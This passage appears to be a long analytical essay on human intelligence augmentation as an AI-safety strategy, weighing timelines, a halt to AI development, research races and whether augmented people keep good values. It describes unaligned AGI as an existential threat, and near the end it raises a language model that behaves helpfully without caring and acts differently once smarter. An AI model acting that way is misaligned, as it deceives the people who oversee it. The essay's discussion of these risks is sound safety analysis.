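With a median of 15 years, there is a 16 per cent chance that AGI has not arrived after 40 years and a 10 per cent chance after 50. If augmented people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, they would be in time in an extra 6 per cent of cases. That assumes they always succeed. If they had only a one-in-five chance of averting disaster, the gain would be about 1 percentage point:

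| Median wait for AGI | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Gain if augmentation always works | Gain if it works one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 0.06 points |
| 15 years | 16% | 10% | 6 points | 1.2 points |
| 30 years | 40% | 31% | 8 points | 1.6 points |

The gain is largest when the median is about 31 years. It shrinks with a longer median because augmented people would probably arrive in time even if they took 50 years.

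In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), TsviBT did this calculation in more detail. He assumed that the augmented people could not solve alignment in the first 20 years after the method exists, and would then need ten stages of research averaging two years each. If the yearly chance of AGI is 5 per cent, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points. Even with the method in 5 years, they would finish before AGI only about 10 per cent of the time. Augmentation could therefore be worth funding even though it would probably come too late.

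Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI is misleading for very short forecasts. With a median of one year, the chance of no AGI after 40 years would be less than one in a trillion, and nobody can be that sure. A more realistic forecast allows for the possibility that current methods stall. Someone might think it 80 per cent likely that AGI is only a few years away, and 20 per cent likely that the median wait is 30 years. Gaining ten years then adds about 1.6 percentage points, or a third of a point if augmentation works one time in five. In a population of eight billion, that is equivalent to about 26 million lives, assuming that AGI would otherwise kill everyone.

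Ten years is a lot to gain, however, and TsviBT allows that people might doubt whether anyone could speed up the plan by even five. With a 15-year median, gaining one year adds about 0.7 points, or 0.14 if augmentation works one time in five.

Whether to work on augmentation also depends on what else the same effort could achieve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much difference people could make in it. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that AGI is near should still prepare for longer timelines if their work would do more than four times as much good in them. TsviBT thinks it might, because very short timelines leave few ways to succeed and hardly anyone works on augmentation. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up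 augmentation.

### Why a halt would have to come first

TsviBT considers a pause in AI development a top priority, but asks, "We pause, and then what?" A delay is useful only if people use it to make the world safer. He argues that when there is only one long-term solution, getting it a year sooner is worth exactly as much as extending the pause by a year. That is correct, but a pause also gives people time to pursue other solutions, such as better treaties or ordinary alignment research.

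The two also make each other more valuable. Suppose that a halt removed all risk for 30 years, after which the yearly risk returned to its old level:

| Median wait without a halt | Gain from ten years' faster augmentation, no halt | Same gain with a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.3 points | 19 points |
| 15 years | 6 points | 23 points |
| 30 years | 8 points | 16 points |

The sooner someone expects advanced AI, the more their case for augmentation depends on a halt to AI development. A halt would probably delay AI by less time than the halt itself lasted, because better chips and ideas could make AI easier to build by the time it ended. TsviBT also expects that some AI research would continue despite a ban.

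In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmentation is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and can't run alongside AI development. Even if AI helped doctors raise people's intelligence well past Einstein's in time, they doubt that those people could design a safe superintelligence quickly enough to win an arms race against competitors who only had to build one that worked.

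This is a strong reason not to rely on augmentation without a halt, but it doesn't justify delaying the biological research. Years of research done before a halt would shorten the time the halt had to last.

### How likely a halt looks in late 2026

In September, Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Two days later, Donald Trump rejected the idea and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He said the only guardrail America needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Fortune, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). On the same day, China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering".

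On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass Congress, and it has not become law.

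Even if the bill passed, it would fit the augmentation-first strategy badly. The pause would end once the rules were in place, probably long before any enhanced child grew up. The permanent ban would suit people who want smarter humans instead of superintelligence, but those who want smarter humans to build safe superintelligence would eventually need Congress to repeal the ban.

An American law also wouldn't bind China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A long halt might keep it there if it froze the present American lead.

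Since September, the US and Chinese governments have shown signs that they may cooperate on AI safety. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. Days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. But neither government has proposed a halt, and the strategy requires one lasting decades. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident. A halt that long therefore looks improbable at present, although an incident could change that quickly.

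### Could AI shorten the wait?

AI could plausibly speed up much of the biology by helping to design proteins, identify which genetic variants cause higher intelligence, and choose better experiments.

Using AI to speed up research would shorten only part of the wait. Suppose that a strong genetic method needs ten years of research, followed by a 20-year childhood. AI that made the research five times as fast would reduce the total only from 30 years to 22. Biologists would also want to see whether monkeys born by the new method survived to adulthood, and AI couldn't make the monkeys mature faster. Good schooling might let a brilliant teenager start research at 15, but probably not much earlier.

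AI could speed up work on adults more than work on embryos, because it wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up. If AI halved the number of experiments needed, a 20-year programme might take ten. But each experiment would still take time, because a person whose brain had improved might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking. If AI does transform biology, the case for working on adults rather than embryos will become stronger.

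The main difficulty is that AI good enough to speed up biology will probably speed up AI research too. Suppose augmentation would take 40 years to make the world safe, including ten years of biological research, and the median wait for AGI is 15 years. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, augmentation would take 35 years and the median wait for AGI would fall to seven and a half. The chance that augmentation would make the world safe before AGI arrived would drop from 16 per cent to 4 per cent. If AI development were halted, biologists could keep using existing AI systems while nobody built more powerful ones.

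## Would smarter people make AI more or less dangerous?

Augmented people could work on alignment, build AGI, or try to stop others from building it, and the danger depends on which of these they speed up most. TsviBT expects augmentation to lower the existential risk from AGI. He had always taken this for granted, but in November 2025 he explained his reasons. Two months later he listed every reason he could find for expecting the opposite. He doesn't believe all of them, but some give him real pause.

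The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* shows the same conflict in Bostrom's book. His principle of "differential technological development" is that people should slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. Human enhancement fits both categories, because it is one path to superintelligence and could also help people learn to control one.

### A race with invented numbers

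Suppose that at the present level of effort, alignment needs 60 more years of work and AGI needs 30. If augmentation makes alignment research *a* times as fast and AGI research *g* times as fast, alignment comes first only if

60/*a* < 30/*g*, which means *a*/*g* > 2.

| Speed of alignment research | Speed of AGI research | Alignment solved after | AGI built after | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
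| Normal | Normal | 60 years | 30 years | AGI, by 30 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 30 years | 15 years | AGI, by 15 years |
| 4 times | 2 times | 15 years | 15 years | Neither |
| 6 times | 2 times | 10 years | 15 years | Alignment, by 5 years |
| 3 times | Normal | 20 years | 30 years | Alignment, by 10 years |

Doubling both speeds halves the gap but leaves the order the same. If unaligned AGI was going to kill everyone, it still does, but 15 years sooner. TsviBT makes this point without numbers, saying that an equal speed-up would only take humanity along its present course faster. Nobody knows the real figures, but whatever they are, speeding up both kinds of research equally from the start doesn't change the chance that alignment comes first.

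Augmentation can make matters worse if people are relying on a treaty instead. Suppose that governments need 20 years to agree on a ban and enforce it, however clever anyone is, and that AGI would take 30 years at the normal pace of research. The treaty then takes effect ten years before AGI would arrive. If augmentation doubles the speed of all research, AGI arrives after 15 years and the treaty is five years late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar problem with AI that speeds up research, where people would have to settle new laws and norms much faster than their institutions were designed to work.

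TsviBT gives several reasons why a treaty might take a fixed time. Explaining the danger of AGI takes a lot of work but few new ideas. Officials need time to absorb the danger and negotiate, and they have other things to worry about. Most of them will also be unaugmented. Still, the time is probably not completely fixed, because drafting rules that rivals will accept and inspectors can enforce is a hard intellectual problem. In this example, the negotiators would have to work only a third faster to finish in 15 years.

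So far the calculation assumes that augmented people are available immediately. If they start work later, less of the race remains for them to influence:

| Augmented people start after | How many times more alignment must speed up than AGI | AGI built after, if they double its speed | A 20-year treaty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2 | 15 years | 5 years late |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 20 years | Just in time |
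| 20 years | 4 | 25 years | 5 years early |
| 25 years | 7 | 27.5 years | 7.5 years early |

Augmentation therefore harms the treaty only if augmented people start work within ten years. Genetic methods can't produce researchers that quickly, but a method for adults might. A late start also makes it much harder for augmented people to solve alignment in time.

A halt to AGI research changes the result, because alignment researchers could keep working during it. At normal speed, the halt would have to last 30 years for alignment to catch up. If augmentation doubled the speed of both alignment and AGI research from the start, 15 years would be enough. So even an equal speed-up would be useful, provided the halt really stopped AGI research.

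### Muehlhauser's worry about growth

Muehlhauser's main worry about augmentation was that faster economic growth and scientific progress would be bad for safety. The argument came largely from Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. Yudkowsky thought that safe AI would need a long series of insights, each building on the last, whereas many people working in parallel could piece together unsafe AI. He also thought that cheap computing power would help the builders of unsafe AI more. He would have preferred a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

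If alignment needs 20 ideas in sequence and each takes three years, the work will take 60 years even with twice as many people. But if AGI research can be divided perfectly among researchers, twice as many people could finish it in 15 years instead of 30. Under these assumptions, a richer world that hired more alignment and AGI researchers would be more likely to build unsafe AI before it solved alignment.

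In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, the researcher Katja Grace replied that Yudkowsky had the effect backwards. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a self-driving car, for instance, can think instead of watching the traffic, and so gets further along a chain of ideas before retiring, when someone else has to start from ignorance. Growth should therefore help the projects that are hardest to divide among people.

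Her reply works better for augmentation than for growth. A richer society can hire more people, but a smarter researcher might need only 18 months for an idea that used to take three years, and so would finish the chain in 30 years. But augmentation would also make very clever people much more common, which would help any project that needs many of them. So a modest gain for everyone may help AGI research more, while a very large gain might help alignment at least as much.

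Economic growth is also a poor measure of how fast AI research moves. One reader of Yudkowsky's post observed that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. Another wanted people to develop AGI in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and slow growth could make such a society less likely. The worry about growth is therefore a weaker argument against augmentation than the worry about which research augmented people would join.

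### Which research would gain most

TsviBT divides AGI research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work and tries them on a huge scale, with large data centres and a lot of publicity. Blue research looks for new ideas. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, but Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

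Blue research would gain the most directly, because it needs difficult ideas that it doesn't yet have. Small groups that now work separately might also be able to combine their results. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can detect a data centre by its chips and electricity use, but can't easily detect a few people with ordinary computers and a new theory.

Red research would gain mainly by attracting people. AI companies offer high salaries and status, and they could deliberately recruit augmented staff. TsviBT notes that people have kept joining these companies even though warnings about extinction are now common. Children who grow up knowing about both the warnings and the salaries may make the same choice.

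He thinks alignment research uses talent less efficiently than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can test an idea on existing systems, and a new training method can be combined with many designs and datasets. But the most important alignment problems may appear only in a real AGI, and progress often means learning why a type of solution can't work. He compares this to P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mathematicians have shown that whole families of proof strategies can't settle it, so newcomers who don't know these results will probably waste their time. He isn't sure the comparison fits the history exactly.

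It follows that alignment needs a few extremely able people, while capabilities research can also use many moderately clever ones. If so, weak methods such as embryo selection are the worst for safety, and advocates of putting augmentation first have another reason to want very large gains in intelligence.

There is an important argument on the other side, which is that alignment is a small field. A reader of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* argued that even a small absolute increase in its talent could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment and 49,000 on AGI, and that 10,000 augmented people join them:

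| Share of the newcomers who choose alignment | Growth of alignment | Growth of AGI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 18% |
| 14% | 140% | 18% |

In the first row, newcomers divide between alignment and AGI research as present researchers do. If 10 per cent choose alignment, the alignment field doubles, even though nine times as many newcomers go to AGI. If 14 per cent do, alignment grows to 2.4 times its size and AGI research to 1.18 times. That is just enough to reverse the order in the first example if speed rises in proportion to staff, which TsviBT doubts. If doubling the number of alignment researchers made the work only 40 per cent faster, most of the advantage would disappear.

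These figures also ignore research done by AI agents such as OpenAI's. By the time genetically enhanced children grow up, AI may do most capabilities research, in which case a few thousand brilliant people would make little difference to it. They might still make a large difference to alignment, if trusted humans are needed to check the AI's work.

### Would abler researchers see the danger and stop?

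Most people who lead AI research don't want everyone to die, and TsviBT expects that smarter ones would notice if they were building something lethal. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of an epidemic and tell how soon it will become dangerous. TsviBT accepts that smart people can deceive themselves, but thinks they do so more easily about distant dangers than near ones; hardly anyone jumps off a roof believing they can fly. Understanding can make an abstract danger feel near, as when someone who knows how HIV spreads sees a needle that was just in the arm of a person with the virus.

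He adds that AI researchers now dismiss many critics as not understanding the technology. Dismissing them would be harder if the critics were obviously smarter and knew more about AI, and if nearly all of them said that nobody should build AGI. Researchers who wanted to continue might lose confidence and find it harder to recruit colleagues.

A commenter on the January essay gave some evidence against this. By the commenter's revised estimate, up to about 7.5 million people have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them work on the risk from AI. Ten years ago the explanation could have been that they had never thought about it, but that is much less plausible now. The commenter concluded that choosing the right problem has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. This evidence isn't decisive, because many of these people may have other jobs or disagree about the danger. TsviBT thought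 the commenter had raised a good question. He guessed that augmentation would still be very valuable, but that the culture in which augmented children grow up would also be important.

Seeing the danger may also not be enough to make people stop. Altman, Musk and Amodei have all called for a slowdown, yet their companies are still building more powerful systems. A leader who expects a rival to continue can understand the risk and still decide not to stop. Augmentation would help only if it also helped people reach agreements or led enough researchers to refuse the work.

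TsviBT's general answer to such objections is that if society reliably turns clever people towards dangerous work, that is a serious problem in itself, and solving it will probably take more brainpower. This shows that the problem is hard, but not that augmented people would solve it before they made it worse. He also sometimes doubts the sincerity of critics who make this claim about society but don't try to find out why it is true. However, someone can sincerely believe that society misuses talent without knowing how to fix it.

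### Keeping augmentation for safety researchers

If augmentation tripled the speed of alignment research and left AGI research unchanged, alignment in the original example would be solved ten years before AGI arrived. This is the appeal of Muehlhauser's idea of keeping an augmentation technique secret among safety researchers.

Muehlhauser himself doubted that this was practical, and most writers seem to reject it. A genetic method would need clinics, suppliers and parents, and its users would have to keep the secret for about 20 years while the children grew up. The children would then be free to work on something else. A drug for adults would be easier to hide, but its makers would need volunteers to test it, and a rival could copy it if a single sample leaked. Muehlhauser also suggested a technique too dangerous for most people to want, which would not need to be secret. But the people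 whose judgement matters most would have to accept a serious risk to their health, and a reckless AI company might find volunteers too.

TsviBT also has ethical objections to restricting access. He sees a strong moral reason to share a method with everyone at once, though he doesn't think an inventor must always do so. Restricting it would also cause a lot of conflict, and he thinks the anger would be justified. This applies especially to genetic methods, because parents already use embryo screening to protect their children from disease. A group that hid such a technology to become smarter than everyone else would give the public good reason to distrust its plans for AI.

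He therefore assumes open access in the January essay, partly because it is the harder test. If augmentation lowers the risk even when anyone can have it, the case for it doesn't depend on choosing the right people.

### Unequal access and concentrated power

Open access would take time. In the discussion of *New cause area*, one critic expected the first users to be rich, ambitious parents whose children would grow up hearing that they were superior to ordinary people. TsviBT agreed that rich people would benefit first, but was confident that the price would fall, possibly to well below that of IVF today.

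Another critic imagined Bulgarians adopting augmentation while Romanians banned it, and predicted from history that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferiors. TsviBT replied that augmented children would vary so much in ability and background that nobody could clearly separate them from other children. That is plausible for small gains but not for large ones. If augmented people's scores had an ordinary spread around a higher average, a random unaugmented person would outscore a random augmented one about 36 per cent of the time with a gain of half an SD, but only about 2 per cent of the time with a gain of 3 SD. The line would be less clear if families chose gains of many different sizes.

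Dictatorships might also impose traits that made their people more useful to the state, and democracies might feel forced to compete. TsviBT doubts that governments could control reproduction without violence on a huge scale. He points out that they could already compel people to use IVF and genetic testing, and as far as he knows they don't. He admits they might be more tempted if the methods worked better. He wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first, international rules to forbid coercion, and scientists to refuse to refine any polygenic score for obedience.

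For AI risk, the more immediate danger is that a rival government would start an AGI race while the children were growing up. TsviBT fears that if one country were raising a generation of geniuses and not sharing the method, others might hurry to build AGI before they fell behind. They would have about 20 years' notice, which is plenty of time to start a race. Sharing the method would reduce this motive, so access between countries may matter even more for AI safety than access within them.

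A large group of early users could become too powerful even if they all meant well. They might form a close community, make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another. Other people might trust them too much and let them build AGI because they said they could do it safely. This possibility is a problem for the November essay, whose argument depends on augmented people speaking out almost unanimously against AGI. Their agreement would be just as persuasive if they were wrong. Open access should help by producing augmented people in many countries and professions, some of whom would be in a position to disagree.

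### Who has to prove what

One of TsviBT's arguments for augmentation is the reversal test. He argues that making many people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AGI, and that the present level is unlikely to be the safest, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

The first step is much less obvious here than in Bostrom and Ord's original argument. If people had always been much less intelligent, they probably wouldn't be close to building AGI. Readers of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* noted that a world stuck with Roman technology would never have to worry about unfriendly AI, though that doesn't make it a good world. A decline that began today wouldn't erase the chips and published research that already exist. But in the treaty example, if all research went at half speed, AGI would take 60 years, leaving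 the negotiators 40 years to spare. Anyone who relies on the treaty can therefore argue that lower intelligence would be safer and higher intelligence more dangerous.

That answer may be unattractive, but it involves no status quo bias. The test detects this bias only in people who think a change in either direction would make things worse. Dai's argument about thresholds similarly implies that a small loss of ability could make an accident less likely.

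TsviBT also gives a reply for people who do think both directions are worse. Institutions, including whatever ability they have to control dangerous technologies, have adapted to people as they are now, and a sudden change would disrupt them. Augmented people would be unfamiliar, so others would find it harder to persuade them, support them, or notice when they were lying or overconfident. Political conflict over augmentation could distract governments from AI. Regulation could then fail suddenly, as it can with tax evasion or pirated films once enough people know how to get away with it.

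The reversal test requires this kind of explanation. LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord as saying that people can often meet the challenge, and other philosophers have tried to. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Monro (2021), in *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, accepts that the test puts the burden of proof on opponents of enhancement and tries to meet it.

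Bostrom and Ord would count the disruption as a one-time transition cost. That is normally a good answer, but it fails if somebody builds an unaligned AGI during the transition, because nobody would survive to enjoy the benefit. The reply about adaptation is therefore a valid objection to a large, fast gain in ability shortly before AGI arrives.

The reply works much less well against a gradual change. A commenter on *New cause area* said that removing lead from children's surroundings can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point, and hardly anyone would oppose this because regulators might not keep up with smarter people. The reply also depends on present institutions being able to control AI reasonably well. Governments have not agreed to halt or slow its development, so there may be less good regulation for augmentation to disrupt than the reply implies.

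Advocates of augmentation therefore can't rely on the reversal test to show that it makes AI safer. If they ask for money on those grounds, they have to show that augmentation would speed up alignment or regulation more than AGI research, and by enough to change which comes first. In the example, enhanced children who started work after 20 years would have to speed up alignment four times as much as AGI, and nobody has shown that they would. People who want to prevent augmentation because of AI must also show that augmented people would arrive early enough to bring AGI forward by a dangerous amount. That case is weak for genetic methods and stronger for a fast method that works on adults. During a long halt, the balance would favour augmentation, as long as governments could also stop the exploratory research that needs only a few clever people and ordinary computers.

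## Would augmented people be wise and keep human values?

To make AI safe, augmented researchers would need good judgement as well as high IQs, and they would have to keep caring about other people. TsviBT compares gaining ability without wisdom to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength. The child wouldn't do much harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but gaining the strength alone would be a disaster. One reader thought this the best argument against augmentation, because the first methods would probably aim at whatever IQ tests measure. How worrying the analogy is depends on how closely judgement correlates with IQ.

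### What IQ tests leave out

The psychologists Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define rationality as choosing good means to one's goals and fitting one's beliefs to the evidence. They distinguish it from intelligence because clever people often make elementary mistakes. For example, many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this question wrong: if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people immediately answer 10p, but the right answer is 5p, because if the ball cost 10p, the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20.

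Other mistakes come from a lack of knowledge. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a virus, and a test detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a person who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the virus. When people are asked to estimate that chance, their most common answer is 95 per cent. Teaching them probability would likely do more to prevent this mistake than raising their IQ by a few points.

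Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on many tasks in probability and scientific reasoning. Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports one's own opinion, was almost uncorrelated with intelligence among university students.

Ritchie (2017) thinks they exaggerate the difference. In a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, the book in which Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak introduced a full test of rational thinking, Ritchie points out that scores on this test had a correlation of 0.695 with a short set of IQ-type tests. That means the two share about 48 per cent of their variance. Both findings can be right, because a single task is a noisy measure and adding up many tasks cancels some of the noise. If 20 tasks each have a correlation of 0.3 with IQ and 0.15 with one another, the correlation between their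 total and IQ is

20 × 0.3 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15) ≈ 0.68.

*Overemphasized “g”* likewise argues that psychologists must show that their measures of bias are reliable before they treat rationality as something separate from intelligence.

The difference between these figures matters a great deal for augmentation. If a gain of 45 IQ points, or 3 SD, improved other kinds of thinking in line with the correlations, an average person would improve as follows:

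| What the test measures | Correlation with IQ | Expected gain | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding myside bias | About 0 | None | 50th |
| A reasoning task with a weak link to IQ | 0.20 | 0.6 SD | 73rd |
| A reasoning task with a stronger link | 0.35 | 1.05 SD | 85th |
| Rational thinking as a whole | 0.695 | 2.1 SD | 98th |

This assumes that higher intelligence causes the better reasoning and that the effect never levels off. Muehlhauser doubted that the effect continues above an IQ of about 140. Studies of ordinary students can't settle this, because few of them score that high, but it matters for the augmentation-first strategy, which needs people far above that level.

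The result for myside bias is the most worrying, because Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who notice when they are rationalising. Being open-minded does not seem to protect people from it. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) describes a questionnaire that asks people whether they agree with statements such as "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues". People with high scores do better on many reasoning tasks, often even after researchers allow for differences in intelligence, but they are no better at avoiding myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, since avoiding myside bias is almost what open-mindedness means.

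Stanovich and Toplak also describe a mistake of their own. In 1999 Stanovich's group added questions about whether people should revise a "belief" when they find evidence against it. Religious people probably thought of their faith, while secular people could think of something trivial, such as preferring Pepsi to Coke. Other researchers later used short questionnaires made up mostly of these questions, and found correlations as strong as −0.70 between open-mindedness and measures of religiosity. Stanovich and Toplak put the real figure at −0.20 to −0.30. Everyone who wrote the questions was secular, and the two admit that they would have noticed the problem sooner if the results had favoured religious people.

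If experts on biased reasoning can make this mistake, augmented researchers probably can too. Stanovich and Toplak think more varied opinions in their laboratory might have prevented the mistake. That is a reason not to rely on a small group of augmented people who all grew up with the same ideas about AI.

### What very clever people choose to work on

High intelligence clearly helps people do science. *The Parable Of The Talents*, a blog essay about ability, puts the average IQ of eminent scientists in some fields at around 150 to 160. It is less clear that intelligence helps people choose the right problem. One commenter, who initially estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, pointed out that almost none of them work on the risk from AI.

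That figure assumes a world average IQ of 100. Another reader objected that this average comes from the richest and healthiest countries, and suggested roughly 90 for the world, which lowers the estimate to about 1 million. The commenter's later figure of 7.5 million came from regional averages, which are unreliable, partly because some countries may test unrepresentative groups of people.

Any of these figures is far larger than the number of people who work on AI safety, but intelligence may still affect who does. Suppose that 3,000 people work on the problem and 300 of them have IQs above 145. If 7.5 million people have IQs that high, one in 25,000 of them works on AI safety, compared with about one in 3 million of everyone else. They would then be more than 100 times as likely to do this work, although some of the difference would reflect who can get the jobs rather than who sees the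 danger.

The low share is still a problem for advocates of augmentation. If one in 25,000 joined the field, ten million new geniuses would add only 400 people.

Philosophers have disappointed Wei Dai too. He had hoped that a significant fraction of them would take up AI safety when the time came, or that society would recruit them and give them the resources they needed, but he says nearly the opposite has happened. He is also puzzled that philosophers who publish estimates of AI risk still put it at around 10 per cent. They may simply disagree with him, so their estimates are weak evidence of poor judgement.

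In reply to the commenter, TsviBT grouped choosing the right problem with other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding people very unlike oneself and organising large groups. He thinks each requires high intelligence and some other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ lets people with those traits achieve much more. People who lack them can partly compensate if they are very clever, work hard and have learned good ways of thinking, but this is inefficient. He therefore thinks parenting and culture would matter alongside IQ.

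TsviBT thinks alignment depends less on IQ than ordinary technical problems do. In his view, it also takes patience, humility about one's own reasoning, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and the ability to stay sane while thinking about strange and frightening things.

If his answer is right and one person in 1,000 has the necessary traits, whatever their IQ, then about 250 of the 250,000 people with IQs above 160 have them. Ten million more people at that level would include 10,000 with the traits, 40 times as many as today, and 9.99 million without them. Such an increase would be excellent for alignment research, which needs a small number of exceptional people. But it could be terrible if many of the others went to work on AGI and the 10,000 couldn't dissuade them.

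One answer is to aim for wisdom directly. *Against the smarts fetish* argues that people who want to do good should give more weight to traits other than intelligence, though it accepts that many of these traits probably correlate with high IQ. A reader of TsviBT's essay wanted a wisdom test like the IQ test, but none exists, and a huge number of people would have to take one before geneticists could use the results. The reader also thought that wisdom is easier to teach than intelligence. If so, schools and parents could teach it to genetically enhanced children as they grow up.

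### Does intelligence make people good?

MIRI began with Yudkowsky's belief that greater intelligence entails greater morality. According to MIRI, he gave it up when he first looked closely at the problem of making AI friendly. The basic reason is that intelligence helps a mind get what it wants, whatever that is. If a mind cared only about sorting pebbles into heaps, greater intelligence would help it sort them more efficiently but wouldn't give it a reason to care about people.

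The same reasoning applies to humans. A cruel person who gains 45 IQ points might understand their victims better without feeling any kinder. The case for augmentation therefore depends on people already having decent values and keeping them as they become smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares have this in mind when they call humans "pre-aligned".

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and wouldn't have to keep their minds intact while growing millions of times larger. They accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab, but think the problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

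These conditions are sensible, but the first works only for adults, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. A pre-aligned person could still be unsafe with unlimited power. Ordinary human motives include ambition and loyalty to one's own side as well as kindness, and dictators have these motives too. Even if augmentation changed nobody's values, other people would still need a way to check what the researchers were doing.

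### How changes to a brain go wrong

Yudkowsky used to be much more worried about augmentation. In a 2009 essay, he argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so an apparent improvement to one part could disrupt the rest.

Yudkowsky's main example was Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of a small piece of chromosome 7. Children who have it often speak early and in complex sentences, and they lack the normal fear of strangers, but some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon explained some of this by the proportions of their brains. The back of the cortex is unusually small while the front is roughly normal, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, have too much influence. Evolution enlarged the front of the cortex on the way from apes to humans, but Yudkowsky warned that enlarging it further might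 upset the balance instead of producing a genius. One reader thought the children might speak well because they practise the one thing they are good at, though this wouldn't explain their lack of fear.

Making several changes is also riskier than making one. If each of ten changes had a 90 per cent chance of working well with the earlier ones, there would be a 35 per cent chance that all ten would. Yudkowsky thought later changes might be even more dangerous, since the brain would already be further from the conditions it evolved for. Some forms of madness might also take a long time to appear.

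Value drift, a change in what someone cares about caused by becoming smarter, could be harder to notice than madness. A person's goals might shift slightly with each improvement, and they would judge every new change by values that had already shifted. In a mild example, one reader said an antidepressant had improved their mood and energy but also drew them into pointless arguments, and they doubted that a less introspective person would have noticed.

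Making the changes slowly helps only if somebody keeps comparing the person with how they started. Suppose each improvement shifts someone's values by 2 per cent of the distance to values that would have horrified them at the start. Fifty shifts in unrelated directions would add up to only about 14 per cent of that distance (2 × √50), but if they were all in the same direction, the person would go the whole way without ever noticing a large change. Friends and colleagues who had not changed might notice how far the person had moved.

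Another reader replied that people's goals change throughout their lives, and that people are usually happy with the result. But their happiness afterwards proves very little, because someone who had lost all empathy might not miss it. Ordinary changes in goals also rarely turn people into sadists, and they don't come with superhuman abilities.

Yudkowsky still wanted people to become smarter, but he called augmenting humans instead of building AI "a desperate race against madness". At the time, he hoped that a well-designed AI could make the changes more safely. He now has much less hope of building such an AI in time, but that doesn't make brains easier to improve. However, his warning was partly a response to people who wanted to be a hundred times as smart, while the researchers he now wants would be only one or two steps beyond Einstein.

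### People with an IQ of 300

In *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an October 2023 post, Soares complained that modern AI engineers build enormous networks without understanding the minds they produce. A writer who posts as jdp replied that the real disagreement is about how far people can trust a complex system when they can't verify its workings in detail. jdp argued that if nobody should trust such a system with superintelligence, then nobody should trust enhanced humans with it either, and Soares could not be comfortable with people who had IQs above 300 and still had "normal status drives and animal instincts".

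The comparison is fair in one respect, because nobody can read a person's values from their neurons. jdp thinks critics underestimate how robust neural networks are, and notes that when researchers remove part of a network, later parts often correct the resulting errors. Another LessWrong reader took the argument further, reasoning that if humans can become much smarter without losing their values, it is easier to believe that people could align AI without augmentation.

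One reply to this reader distinguishes good behaviour from good intentions. A language model may give helpful answers through a process that has nothing to do with caring about people, so it might behave quite differently if it became much smarter. Humans care about one another to some extent, and should continue to unless someone radically rearranges their brains.

In the discussion of Soares's post, another participant argued from experience instead. On this view, everyone is born into a world where other people already have power, so people know that most humans care about each other, even though they don't know why, but they have no such experience with AI.

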